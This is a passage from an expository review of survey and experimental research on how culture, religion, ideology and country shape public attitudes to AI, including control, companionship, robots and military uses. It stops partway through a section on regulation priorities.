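Moral traditionalism is not consistently linked to attitudes to AI. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with liberal views on reproduction, sex and the family were more likely to call AI good in the mixed group of countries, but found no such link in the secular countries. In their table, the fourth most favourable group and the least favourable group both typically hold strict views on personal morality.

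### Experiments on thinking about God

An experiment might show whether religion changes how people respond to AI, but a survey cannot. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. They prompted some participants to think about God and then offered recommendations from a human or an AI, on subjects ranging from films and food to investment funds and dental treatment. Those who had thought about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation.

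Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They tested whether AI might instead appeal to believers because it is mysterious, like God, and found no support for this. They also reported data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors, which are programs that manage investments, and these data were consistent with the experiments.

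Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. According to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the correlations between thinking about God and relying on AI were between 0.00 and 0.03 in the first four experiments, and the overall effect was not statistically different from zero. A correlation of 0.03 would mean, for example, that 51.5% of people who thought about God chose the AI, compared with 48.5% of the others.

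Karataş and Cutright (2024) proposed in *Reply to Moore et al* that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they thought of AI beforehand. Either is possible, but people who follow the instruction may differ from those who ignore it, for instance by being more religious or more patient. An analysis limited to those who complied would therefore lose the benefit of random assignment.

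Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why the five had failed. Similarly, nine earlier studies had reported that reminders of God made people take more risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 participants in all, that found no such effect. The robo-advisor data are weak support on their own, because countries and people that differ in religion also differ in many other ways. There is currently no good evidence that thinking about God makes people more willing to take advice from an AI.

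### Party and ideology in the United States and Germany

Rice and Wu could not study political ideology because Pew's survey did not ask about it. They cite an American survey from early 2020 by Yang and colleagues, in which liberals supported AI more than conservatives did. Liberals also trusted scientists more, which fits the link between optimism about science and optimism about AI.

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 to rate how important different factors are when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The table gives the average ratings.

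| What the AI service should do | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate and reliable results | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Avoid illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Reduce bias between groups of people | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Promote positive values and an ideal picture of society | 4.6 | 4.4 |

Supporters of the Democratic Party in the US and the Greens in Germany gave all four aims more importance than others in their country did. In both countries, people on the left also cared more than people on the right about accuracy, safety and reducing bias. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected disagreement mainly over bias and ideal pictures of society, rather than accuracy, because American conservatives often see such interventions as political.

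These differences were small compared with others in the same survey. Women rated the prevention of harmful content about half a point higher than men with similar views and backgrounds. People who strongly supported free speech gave slightly more importance to reducing bias, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected them to be more critical of adjusting AI output to make it fairer. The researchers suggest that people may not think of AI output as speech that deserves protection.

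Party support made more difference to views on reducing bias in Germany than in the United States, which is surprising given how divided American politics is. The comparison may be misleading because the parties differ so much in size. About 15% of German respondents supported the Greens, while 47% of American respondents supported or leaned towards the Democrats. Supporters of a small party are usually more alike, and further from the national average, than supporters of a large one.

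None of this shows whether Democrats or Republicans are more optimistic about AI in 2026. Yang and colleagues measured support for AI, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured what people want from it, so comparing the two surveys cannot reveal a trend. Both surveys also predate the sharp rise in concern among young Americans. Young adults probably make up more of the Democrats' supporters than of the Republicans', but this alone would have changed the gap between the parties only slightly. If people under 30 were 25% of one party's supporters and 15% of the other's, the 16-point rise in their concern since 2024 would have changed the gap by less than two points.

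### Whether one ideological pattern holds across borders

In the United States in 2020, people on the left were more favourable to AI, but this pattern does not seem to hold everywhere. Rice and Wu cite a national survey in Spain in which people with egalitarian views, who are usually on the left, were more opposed to AI than others.

One possible reason is that being on the left combines attitudes that have opposite effects on people's opinions of AI. Trust in science and openness to change may make a person more optimistic, while a strong concern for equality may make them more afraid that AI's owners will take most of the gains. Consistent with this, Flanders and Nungsari found that in the highly secular, liberal group, a third of whom are Canadian, people who favoured redistribution and state protection were less likely to call AI good than those who did not.

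Flanders and Nungsari measured several parts of ideology separately, so the relationship between each part and calling AI good can be compared across their three groups of countries. The table shows these relationships within each group, with the other values held constant.

| Value | Religious-traditional countries | Mixed countries | Secular countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science optimism | No clear link | More favourable | Much more favourable |
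| Liberal views on sex, family and reproduction | No clear link | More favourable | No clear link |
| Secular rather than religious reasoning | No clear link | No clear link | More favourable |
| Openness to immigrants and other outsiders | No clear link | No clear link | More favourable |
| Confidence that institutions are honest and competent | No clear link | More favourable | More favourable |

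No value in the table has a clear link with AI optimism in all three groups. The religious-traditional group has blanks partly because it contains only four countries, which makes any estimate less certain. For the same reason, a value marked "no clear link" in one column and "more favourable" in another may have similar effects in both groups. The differences between the groups were too large to put down to chance only for science optimism and liberal views on personal life. Of these two results, only the one for science optimism held up when Flanders and Nungsari limited the analysis to countries surveyed from 2024.

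**Authoritarian attitudes** are not consistently linked to optimism about AI. Flanders and Nungsari combined 20 questions about obedience, security, harsh punishment and the use of force, and did not report a clear link with opinions of AI in any of the three groups of countries. Support for military rule was among the best predictors of these opinions in a few countries, but not in most. People who value order might like AI as a means of surveillance and control, or dislike it because it disrupts the order they know, and the two reactions could cancel out.

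**Populist attitudes** are harder to assess because the survey has no single measure of populism. Two attitudes common among populists, reluctance to leave decisions to experts and hostility to immigrants and other outsiders, were both associated with less favourable views of AI. Among people hostile to outsiders, 51% called AI good, six points below the average.

Populists also typically distrust those in power, but the effect of this distrust is less clear. In the mixed and secular countries, people who thought their institutions corrupt or incompetent were less favourable to AI. Yet in the program's predictions for all 24 countries, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could count towards an unfavourable view. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may be optimistic about AI because they trust their institutions to direct it well, and others because they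 distrust those institutions so much that they would prefer a machine. They cite a study by Molina and Sundar in which people who distrusted humans more also had more trust in AI to moderate online content.

Political ideology is hard to compare across countries, partly because "left" and "right" mean different things in different places, as Rice and Wu point out. For example, a Polish conservative may favour more generous state benefits than an American conservative would. Even if a survey asked everyone to place themselves on the same left–right scale, people in different countries who chose the same position might agree on little else.

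### Views of AI and views of who should regulate it

People's opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they think society should regulate it. In the 2020 American survey that Rice and Wu cite, conservatives viewed big technology companies' effect on society more negatively than liberals did, but were less willing to have the government regulate those companies. Liberals were more favourable to both AI and regulation.

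Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results also show what people want an AI to do, but not who they think should make it do that. A Democrat who wants less biased answers might favor a law, an industry standard or a choice of competing products. Republicans who care less about bias might still want the government to restrict AI companies' access to military secrets or to children at home.

Trust in a regulator depends partly on who runs it. Pew found that people excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it, but this trust may also change after elections, as supporters of the winning party come to trust the government more and supporters of the losing party trust it less. Partisans' answers about regulation could therefore change even if their views of AI did not. Flanders and Nungsari propose an experiment that would help separate attitudes to AI from trust in whoever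 controls it. Researchers would describe an AI system with the same abilities to everyone, but randomly vary who owns it, which institution uses it, who benefits and how much humans oversee it.

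## The relationship with AI that people want in different cultures

A few psychologists have studied what people want an ideal AI to be like and whether this depends on culture, whereas most surveys ask people to judge the AI they know or expect. In the most detailed study, Chinese respondents wanted more connection with AI than white Americans did, and more of them wanted an AI with autonomy, but they still thought it important for people to control it.

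Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI, and that most of the evidence concerns trust and general attitudes. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the United States, China and Japan, and the Japanese results often don't fit the idea of a common East Asian attitude.

### Independent and interdependent selves

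*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory about how people see themselves. People with an independent model of self see themselves as unique individuals, separate from other people and from their physical surroundings. They see their own goals and feelings as the source of their actions, and the environment as a passive background to act on. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to others and to their surroundings, and adjust their behaviour to the situation.

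Psychologists have mostly used these models to study how people treat each other. Ge and colleagues extend them to AI by treating it as part of a person's environment. They predict that people who want to shape their environment will want to control an AI and prefer it to stay in the background, while people who are used to being shaped by their environment will be more comfortable with an AI that has initiative, feelings and a place in social life.

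Earlier research had found that the independent model was more common among European Americans and the interdependent model more common among Chinese people, while African Americans drew on both. Ge and colleagues therefore predicted that European Americans would want the most control over AI, Chinese people would want the most connection with it, and African Americans would fall in between. These predictions are about averages, as people within each group differ and the independent model is more common in some regions of China than in others.

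A pilot study tested whether the groups differed in this way. It asked 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people to choose which of seven pictures was closest to their ideal relationship between a person and an environment. Each picture had two arrows whose sizes represented how strongly the person and the environment influenced each other. The scale ran from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese respondents. The Chinese average was clearly lower than both American ones, but the two American groups did not clearly differ. All three averages were within half a point of the midpoint of 4, so no group as a whole wanted either side to dominate.

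### Control, connection and the ideal AI

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read a short description of AI and then one of six scenarios, chosen at random, about a future AI that makes predictions and decisions. Depending on the scenario, the AI would run a home, look after people's well-being, improve teamwork, guide learning, find faults on an assembly line or help to conserve endangered species. The paper's table labels the last scenario "wildfire conservation", but the description is about wildlife. Respondents then rated how important it is for people to have control over what this AI does and to have a sense of connection with it, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important).

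| Average rating | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 4.01 |
| Importance of connection with AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 3.17 |

European Americans rated control 0.49 points higher and connection 1.20 points lower than Chinese respondents did. African Americans' ratings were close to those of European Americans on control and between those of the other two groups on connection.

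All three groups rated control well above the midpoint of the scale. Chinese respondents rated control and connection as almost equally important, while European Americans rated control far higher than connection. Across all respondents, the two ratings were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.24), so people who wanted one did not usually reject the other.

Ge and colleagues also asked respondents to choose between a less active and a more active version of an ideal AI on each of nine points. They call the more active versions "capacities to influence". They coded the less active version as 1 and the more active one as 2, so an average of 1.28 means that 28% chose the more active version. The table converts their averages into percentages.

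| Preferred an AI that … | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| has autonomy, rather than little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| maintains a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| needs care as well as providing it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
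| has a body or other tangible form | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| acts spontaneously | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

On every point, more than half of Chinese respondents chose the more active AI, although the lowest share, 52%, is too close to half to be a clear majority. No American group reached half on any point. With samples of this size, chance could move each percentage by up to ten points, much less than the gaps between Chinese respondents and European Americans.

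The choice about autonomy did not specify how much autonomy the AI would have, or over what. The preference of 76% of Chinese respondents for an AI with autonomy is therefore compatible with the same group's rating of 3.72 for control.

Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in how much importance people placed on control over AI, 17% in how much they placed on connection with it, and 33% in the nine choices combined. The 5% for control is about as small as the share that nationality explains in opinion polls about AI. Someone's culture would be a much better guide to whether they want an AI with feelings than to how much they care about controlling it.

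### Other possible reasons for the gap

The three groups differed in more than culture. The Chinese respondents were younger (32 on average, compared with 40 for European Americans and 37 for African Americans) and more often male (70%, compared with 46% and 52%). They also placed themselves higher on their country's income scale and said they were less familiar with AI. They came from various parts of China, but the researchers recruited them online in Beijing, so they can't represent the country as a whole.

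Differences in age, gender, income and familiarity with AI do not seem to explain the results. When Ge and colleagues controlled for them, the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents shrank only from 0.49 to 0.44 for control, and grew slightly for connection. The results were also the same when they included people who had failed the attention checks. But the researchers did not control for education or occupation, and they suggest that people's need to belong, tolerance of ambiguity or fear of losing a job to AI might matter.

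Response habits can't explain the whole pattern either. A habit of agreeing would have raised the Chinese ratings of both control and connection, but the Chinese rating of control was lower. A preference for middle answers might have pulled that rating down towards 3, but the Chinese rating of connection was further from the midpoint than the European American one. Translation may have had some effect, since only the Chinese respondents answered in Chinese. But it can't explain why African Americans rated connection half a point higher than European Americans, because both groups answered in English.

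A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not measure people's models of the self and their wishes for AI in the same study. The pilot suggests that Chinese people and Americans differ in the relationship they want with their environment, and the main study suggests that they differ in what they want from AI. Neither study shows whether individuals with a more interdependent model of the self want more connection with AI. Inferring this from the group averages would be an ecological fallacy.

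Ge and colleagues did test a later step in their argument, that Chinese respondents preferred a more active AI because they cared less about control and more about connection. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. In their model, caring less about control accounted for about 13% of the difference between Chinese respondents and European Americans, and caring more about connection for about 31%. More than half remained unexplained. The 31% may be too high, because one of the nine choices was whether an AI should maintain a personal connection with people, which is almost the same question as the rating of connection. Since people gave all these answers in one sitting, the analysis also cannot show which attitude came first.

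The score for the nine choices combines qualities that people may judge very differently. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Calling AI autonomous made it seem more threatening than calling it sentient did, while calling it sentient did more to make people think it had a mind and deserved moral consideration. A score that adds the two qualities together would not distinguish someone who rejects autonomous AI as dangerous from someone who rejects an AI with feelings as absurd.

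Control and connection were each measured with a single question, and the scenarios all concerned fairly ordinary uses of AI. The 116 Chinese respondents were split among six scenarios, so only about 19 read each one, too few to tell whether people wanted more control over a well-being AI than over one in a factory. No scenario involved an AI far more capable than people or one that held public power.

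The results also don't show how people would behave with a real AI. Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) reports that the researchers next aimed to test how reliable and valid their new measures are. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by late 2026, but several teams have studied related wishes in other samples.

### Emotional bonds with chatbots

Connection can range from a pleasant tone to friendship. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two studies by Folk, Wu and Heine of 1,659 people's views on bonding with chatbots.

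Folk and colleagues first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent at a Canadian university. The students said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups put the chatbot last, but the gap between the stranger and the chatbot was about one standard deviation for students of European descent and a quarter of that for students of East Asian descent.

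The students then all read the same text conversation, after which one person reported feeling emotionally connected to the other party. The researchers told some students that the other party was a human and others that it was a chatbot. Both cultural groups approved less of the bond with a chatbot, and the gap was larger among students of European descent. It was no longer clearly larger when the researchers included students who had misidentified the other party in a comprehension check.

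East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more than those born in Canada did. This fits the idea that growing up in Canada makes people less open to chatbots, although some of the students born abroad may have come from other Western countries.

The second study compared 314 people in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while Americans expected the reverse. Chinese participants also approved of someone's bond with a chatbot about as much as a bond with a human, whereas Americans approved of it clearly less.

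The Japanese results were mixed. Japanese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to a friend or stranger, more than Americans did. But when someone else bonded with a chatbot instead of a human, their approval fell about as much as Americans' did. They also found the conversation more unnerving than Americans did, whether it was with a chatbot or a human. Setionago writes that both Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive than Americans. That is true of both groups' own expected enjoyment, but not of Japanese participants' reactions to other people's bonds with chatbots.

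These studies were stronger for asking about friends and strangers as well as chatbots. East Asian participants generally expected to enjoy talking to friends and strangers less than Western participants did, so their higher ratings for chatbots do not come from liking conversation more or rating everything higher.

Folk and colleagues attribute part of the difference to anthropomorphism, or seeing human qualities in nonhuman things. Chinese participants saw the most human qualities in technology, followed by Japanese participants and then Americans. Anthropomorphism accounted for part of the gap in expected enjoyment, even after the researchers allowed for how much advanced technology people encountered in daily life.

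The evidence from the Canadian students was weaker. The general measure of anthropomorphism did not explain the gap between the two groups. A single question about whether robots are conscious, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, explained about a tenth of it. In both studies, enjoying conversations with chatbots might also lead people to see them as more human. Neither study had participants talk to a chatbot.

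### Real conversations in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. They chatted in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food, then rated GPT-4o from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

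The countries fell into two clusters. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. On this measure, Japanese and Korean users resembled Americans and Germans more than they resembled Indonesians. The countries in the second cluster are also richer, so national income could explain the difference instead of culture.

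About 76% of all participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used. This preference was stronger in countries that differ more culturally from the United States. Participants answered after a short, harmless conversation, so the result does not show how many people would want a humanlike AI to give medical advice or manage their money.

In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to different versions of the chatbot. Some versions had a human name and picture, an informal tone and varying response speeds. Some were warm and asked friendly questions. Others had both sets of features or neither. People who used the version with both wrote more messages than those who used the version with neither, but they did not trust it more, as measured by a game in which they decided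 how many points to hand over to the AI.

In Brazil, humanlike features made people more willing to use the AI again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, a chatbot with a human name and manner but no added warmth made people less willing to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend, and they also said they trusted it less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may expect more of them and notice more quickly when they seem fake. This explanation is speculative, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions about any one country because each version was tested with only about 100 people per country.

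*CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant differences between four countries in how people reacted to companion-like behaviour by an AI, although average ratings of AI differed substantially between the countries. Culture might therefore affect how humanlike or likeable people find AI in general more than how they respond to particular design features. The Brazilian and Japanese results are evidence against this, but they need repeating with larger samples.

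The ten countries in the largest study of real conversations don't include China, because people there could not access the AI model. So the study can't be used to check the Chinese results of Ge and colleagues or Folk and colleagues, but it casts doubt on extending those results to Japan and South Korea.

### Animism and Buddhism

Researchers often cite religion to explain why East Asians are open to humanlike machines. Animist traditions such as Shinto, a Japanese religion, hold that objects, places and other parts of nature have spirits, and some Buddhist traditions teach that even mountains and rivers can attain Buddhahood. Christianity and much Western philosophy sharply separate humans from everything else. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes the usual argument that this history makes Koreans and Japanese more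 willing than Germans and Americans to believe that robots have a mental life. The traditions could have this effect even on people who don't practise them, because the ideas may survive in stories and customs.

Some results fit the argument. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants saw a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than Americans did, but no more competent. The researchers attributed this to stronger animism in China, citing other studies. Folk and colleagues also found more animism among Chinese and Japanese adults than among Americans.

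But several predictions of the religious explanation fail. The two groups of Canadian students did not differ in animism, yet they differed in their attitudes to chatbots. Japanese users also found GPT-4o less humanlike than Egyptians, Nigerians, Mexicans and Brazilians did, most of whom are Muslims or Christians. If Shinto and Buddhist traditions were the main cause, Japanese users should have found it more humanlike. The tendency to see human qualities in things is not confined to East Asia either. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a study that found more anthropomorphism among adults in India and China than in the United States.

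Users mostly attributed their impressions of a chatbot to how it wrote, which also counts against a religious explanation. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made the AI seem human or not, 32% of users mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned a soul or consciousness, though religious ideas might influence people without their being aware of it.

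The same belief may also have different effects in different places. According to *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, by Ikari, Sato and colleagues, animism and anthropocentrism (the belief that humans are at the centre of the world) relate differently to moral concern for robots in the United States and Japan. A country's average level of animism would therefore not be enough to predict how its people treat robots.

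Ge and colleagues also suggest that "anthropomorphism" may be the wrong word for how people in some cultures see machines. People could regard a machine as active, and even alive, without thinking of it as human. They cite Indigenous thinkers in North America and Hawaii who have proposed treating AI as kin. A questionnaire that measures only how human a machine seems would miss this kind of connection.

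### Japanese and Western views of robots

Research does not consistently support Japan's reputation for loving robots. Folk and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bartneck and others in which Americans were more positive about robots than Japanese people, and a later study in which the result depended on the robot's design. They also note that most such studies had too few participants to be reliable.

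Tests of automatic associations, which do not rely on what people say, showed little difference between staff at a Japanese university and staff at an American one. Both groups associated humans more than robots with pleasant things, although the Japanese staff had far more experience with robots. Americans may even be more likely than Japanese people to anthropomorphize, as they seemed to be in a comparison of chatbot users in the two countries.

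Earlier studies found that Americans blame a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, compared moral judgements of this kind in Japan and the United States and found them similar.

A comparison of Japan with Germany found the opposite of the stereotype. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall and described an encounter with it in public. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

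| Rating of the cleaning robot | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept such robots in their city | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Expected enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 |
| Wish for humanlike robots | 3.34 | 3.55 |

Both groups were willing to have the robots in their city. They differed slightly in acceptance, trust and enjoyment, but Zeng and colleagues compared 21 ratings, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance. The differences in fear and threat are much more certain. The groups did not clearly differ in how humanlike they wanted robots to be, a rating that addresses what people want more directly than most of the others.

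People in Germany and Japan also seemed to accept the robot for different reasons. In Zeng and colleagues' statistical model, acceptance depended directly on whether people found the robot useful and interesting in Germany, and on trust and fear in Japan. What other people would think of the robots mattered equally in both countries. These reasons are tentative because Zeng and colleagues inferred causes from a single survey.

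Someone may find a street-cleaning robot threatening and still enjoy an AI companion that listens, so these results do not directly contradict those of Folk and colleagues. But they make it hard to argue that Japanese culture produces a general fondness for machines.

### Films and fiction

Stories about intelligent machines might explain why people in different cultures imagine AI differently. Ge and colleagues contrast American films such as *The Terminator* with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot companion, played by a real android, reads poems to a dying woman. American audiences were astonished that the androids could be more sensitive than the humans.

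The words for AI may carry different associations in different languages. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarise an argument by Cave and Dihal that the English word "intelligence" has historical links with domination and eugenics, which may have encouraged Western stories of machines that take over. The Japanese term for AI, *jinkō chinō*, suggests an intelligence that includes wisdom, emotion and social life, like that of the fictional robot Astro Boy.

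A critic can find a film to illustrate almost any national attitude, so such examples are weak evidence that fiction shapes what people want from AI. Stories may also reflect people's existing views of machines rather than shape them, and Ge and colleagues did not ask respondents which films they had seen. The literary scholar Esselborn finds a fundamental scepticism about machines in Germany, but the Germans in Zeng and colleagues' survey were less afraid of the cleaning robot than the Japanese. Researchers could test the effect of fiction by randomly assigning people in several countries to watch films about friendly or hostile machines, then asking what kind of AI they want.

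### Wishes in people's own words

Questions about control, connection or humanlike machines suggest these ideas to people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead analysed 1,500 people's own descriptions, written in English, of how an AI language model should behave. The participants were all paid online workers and came from 75 countries, although few were from the Global South.

The most common wish by far was for truthfulness, which 49% mentioned. Of the 229 people who brought up humanlike behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Some asked for a friend who would make them feel heard, while others found that idea creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships.

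Many wanted to keep making decisions themselves. About 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, in some cases because they wanted to make up their own minds. Another 5% asked for an AI that obeys. Only four people mentioned autonomy for the AI, and three of them opposed it.

Some of these wishes varied by region. People from German-speaking Europe were about 21 percentage points more likely than people from most other regions to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty. People from the Nordic countries were about 19 points more likely to want an AI that adapts to its user or the situation, and Latin Americans were about 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The analysis was exploratory, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers highlighted no regional difference in the wish for humanlike behaviour. Men were about 12 points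 less likely than women to ask for a friendly, caring or helpful AI.

These answers do not refute the cultural differences that Ge and colleagues found, because people tend to write down what is on their minds and leave out what they take for granted. Most respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot that answers questions, and autonomy hardly comes up with such a tool. Someone who never mentions autonomy might still choose it if offered it as one of two options.

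## Who would let AI decide, by country and by group

People are generally more willing to let AI advise on a serious decision than decide alone, even in countries where most people expect AI to do good. When Ge and colleagues asked people to describe an ideal AI, most Chinese respondents preferred one with autonomy but still thought that controlling it was important. Other researchers have asked about decisions that affect other people, such as whom to attack in a war, hire or release from prison. Their results suggest that optimists are more willing than pessimists to let AI act alone, but that many optimists also want strict rules and a human in charge.

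### Military AI in nine countries

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied attitudes to AI in war. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries for them between January and March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found each of six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

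In the three uses that do not directly involve killing, AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends safe evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies possible targets for air strikes, suggests ways to attack during combat, or runs a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses. The last column shows how much lower people rated the system that destroys enemy units by itself than the one that only suggests attacks.

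| Country | Finds supply routes | Suggests attacks | Destroys enemy units by itself | Fall from suggesting to acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 0.22 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 0.42 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 0.28 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 0.52 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 0.36 |
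| Germany | 4.91 to 5.33 for the three non-lethal uses | 4.80 | 4.15 | 0.65 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 0.56 |

The German figure for finding supply routes alone is 5.33. In every country, people gave the system that acts by itself the lowest rating of the six. Its average rating was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain, where the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

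Human control seems to matter to people mainly when an AI can kill. Across the nine countries, the average rating was 0.42 points lower for the system that carries out attacks than for the one that suggests them. It was only 0.06 points lower for the system that controls drones to disrupt communications than for the one that recommends evacuation routes, although the researchers classed the drones as autonomous. The comparison is imperfect because the uses differ in other ways, and only the description of the lethal system says that no human intervenes. That system is also defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect people to object more to an autonomous weapon used for attack.

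Chinese respondents rated all six uses highly, but their ratings fell by exactly the nine-country average when AI acts alone, which was more than in Spain, Italy, Finland or Taiwan. So China's high rating for the autonomous system reflects a favourable view of military AI in general more than indifference to whether a human is involved. Differences in how people use rating scales should also distort the fall less than the ratings themselves.

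The averages leave out people who did not answer. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who rated none of the uses were more often older, female and less educated, and they objected more strongly to lethal autonomy. Only 674 French respondents rated the autonomous system, compared with 903 Chinese. If the others had given it an average of 3 (an invented figure), the French average would fall from 4.42 to 3.96 and the Chinese average from 4.98 to 4.79, widening the gap from 0.56 to 0.83 points.

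People also seem to strongly support a principle without always applying it. Average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Spaniards, for example, averaged 6.09 but still gave the autonomous defence system a rating of 4.87, so many of them must have held both views. They may have made an exception for defence against an attacker, or agreed with the principle without thinking of a case in which following it would have a downside.

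### What predicts support for military AI

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people judge military AI by their opinion of AI in general, their moral view of machines that kill, or their view of military force. They measured the perceived benefits of AI, which is close to AI optimism, with four statements, such as that AI will bring economic growth and help governments manage crises. They called people "hawkish" if they considered military force necessary and justified.

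The table shows how each characteristic relates to the ratings when the others are held constant. For education and gender, it compares two groups. For the other characteristics, it gives the difference in points on the seven-point rating scale associated with an increase of one standard deviation.

| Characteristic | Average of all six uses | System that destroys enemy units by itself |
|---|---|---|
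| Sees more benefits in AI | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| More hawkish | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees more risks in AI | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Older | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Stronger moral objection to lethal autonomy | −0.02 (unclear) | −0.17 |
| Male | +0.10 | +0.06 (unclear) |
| Master's degree or higher | 0.00 (unclear) | −0.14 |

Optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of people's opinions, even of the autonomous weapon. Moral objections to lethal autonomy made a clear difference to opinions of that weapon but almost none to opinions of military AI as a whole. Objecting to "killer robots" does not seem to lead people to object to an AI that reads satellite images.

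The researchers expected people who see more risks in AI to be less supportive, but found the opposite. They suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful, and want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Others may regard AI as important, for good and ill. A third possibility is that some people choose high numbers on any scale, which made them appear both more worried and more supportive. This habit would also exaggerate the link between optimism and support. It cannot explain why people with stronger moral objections were less supportive, because it would have weakened that pattern.

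Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, much as in the surveys of optimism. Nearly half of the variation between countries disappeared once the model controlled for individual attitudes, so countries differ partly because some have more optimists or more hawks.

Views on foreign policy also mattered in some countries. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI, as were people in the United States and Britain who trusted the United States more. Willingness to give an AI military tasks can thus depend on whom people expect to fight, not just on their opinion of AI.

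### Priorities for regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between priorities that might conflict. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 members of online panels in seven countries. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

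- whether the aim was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
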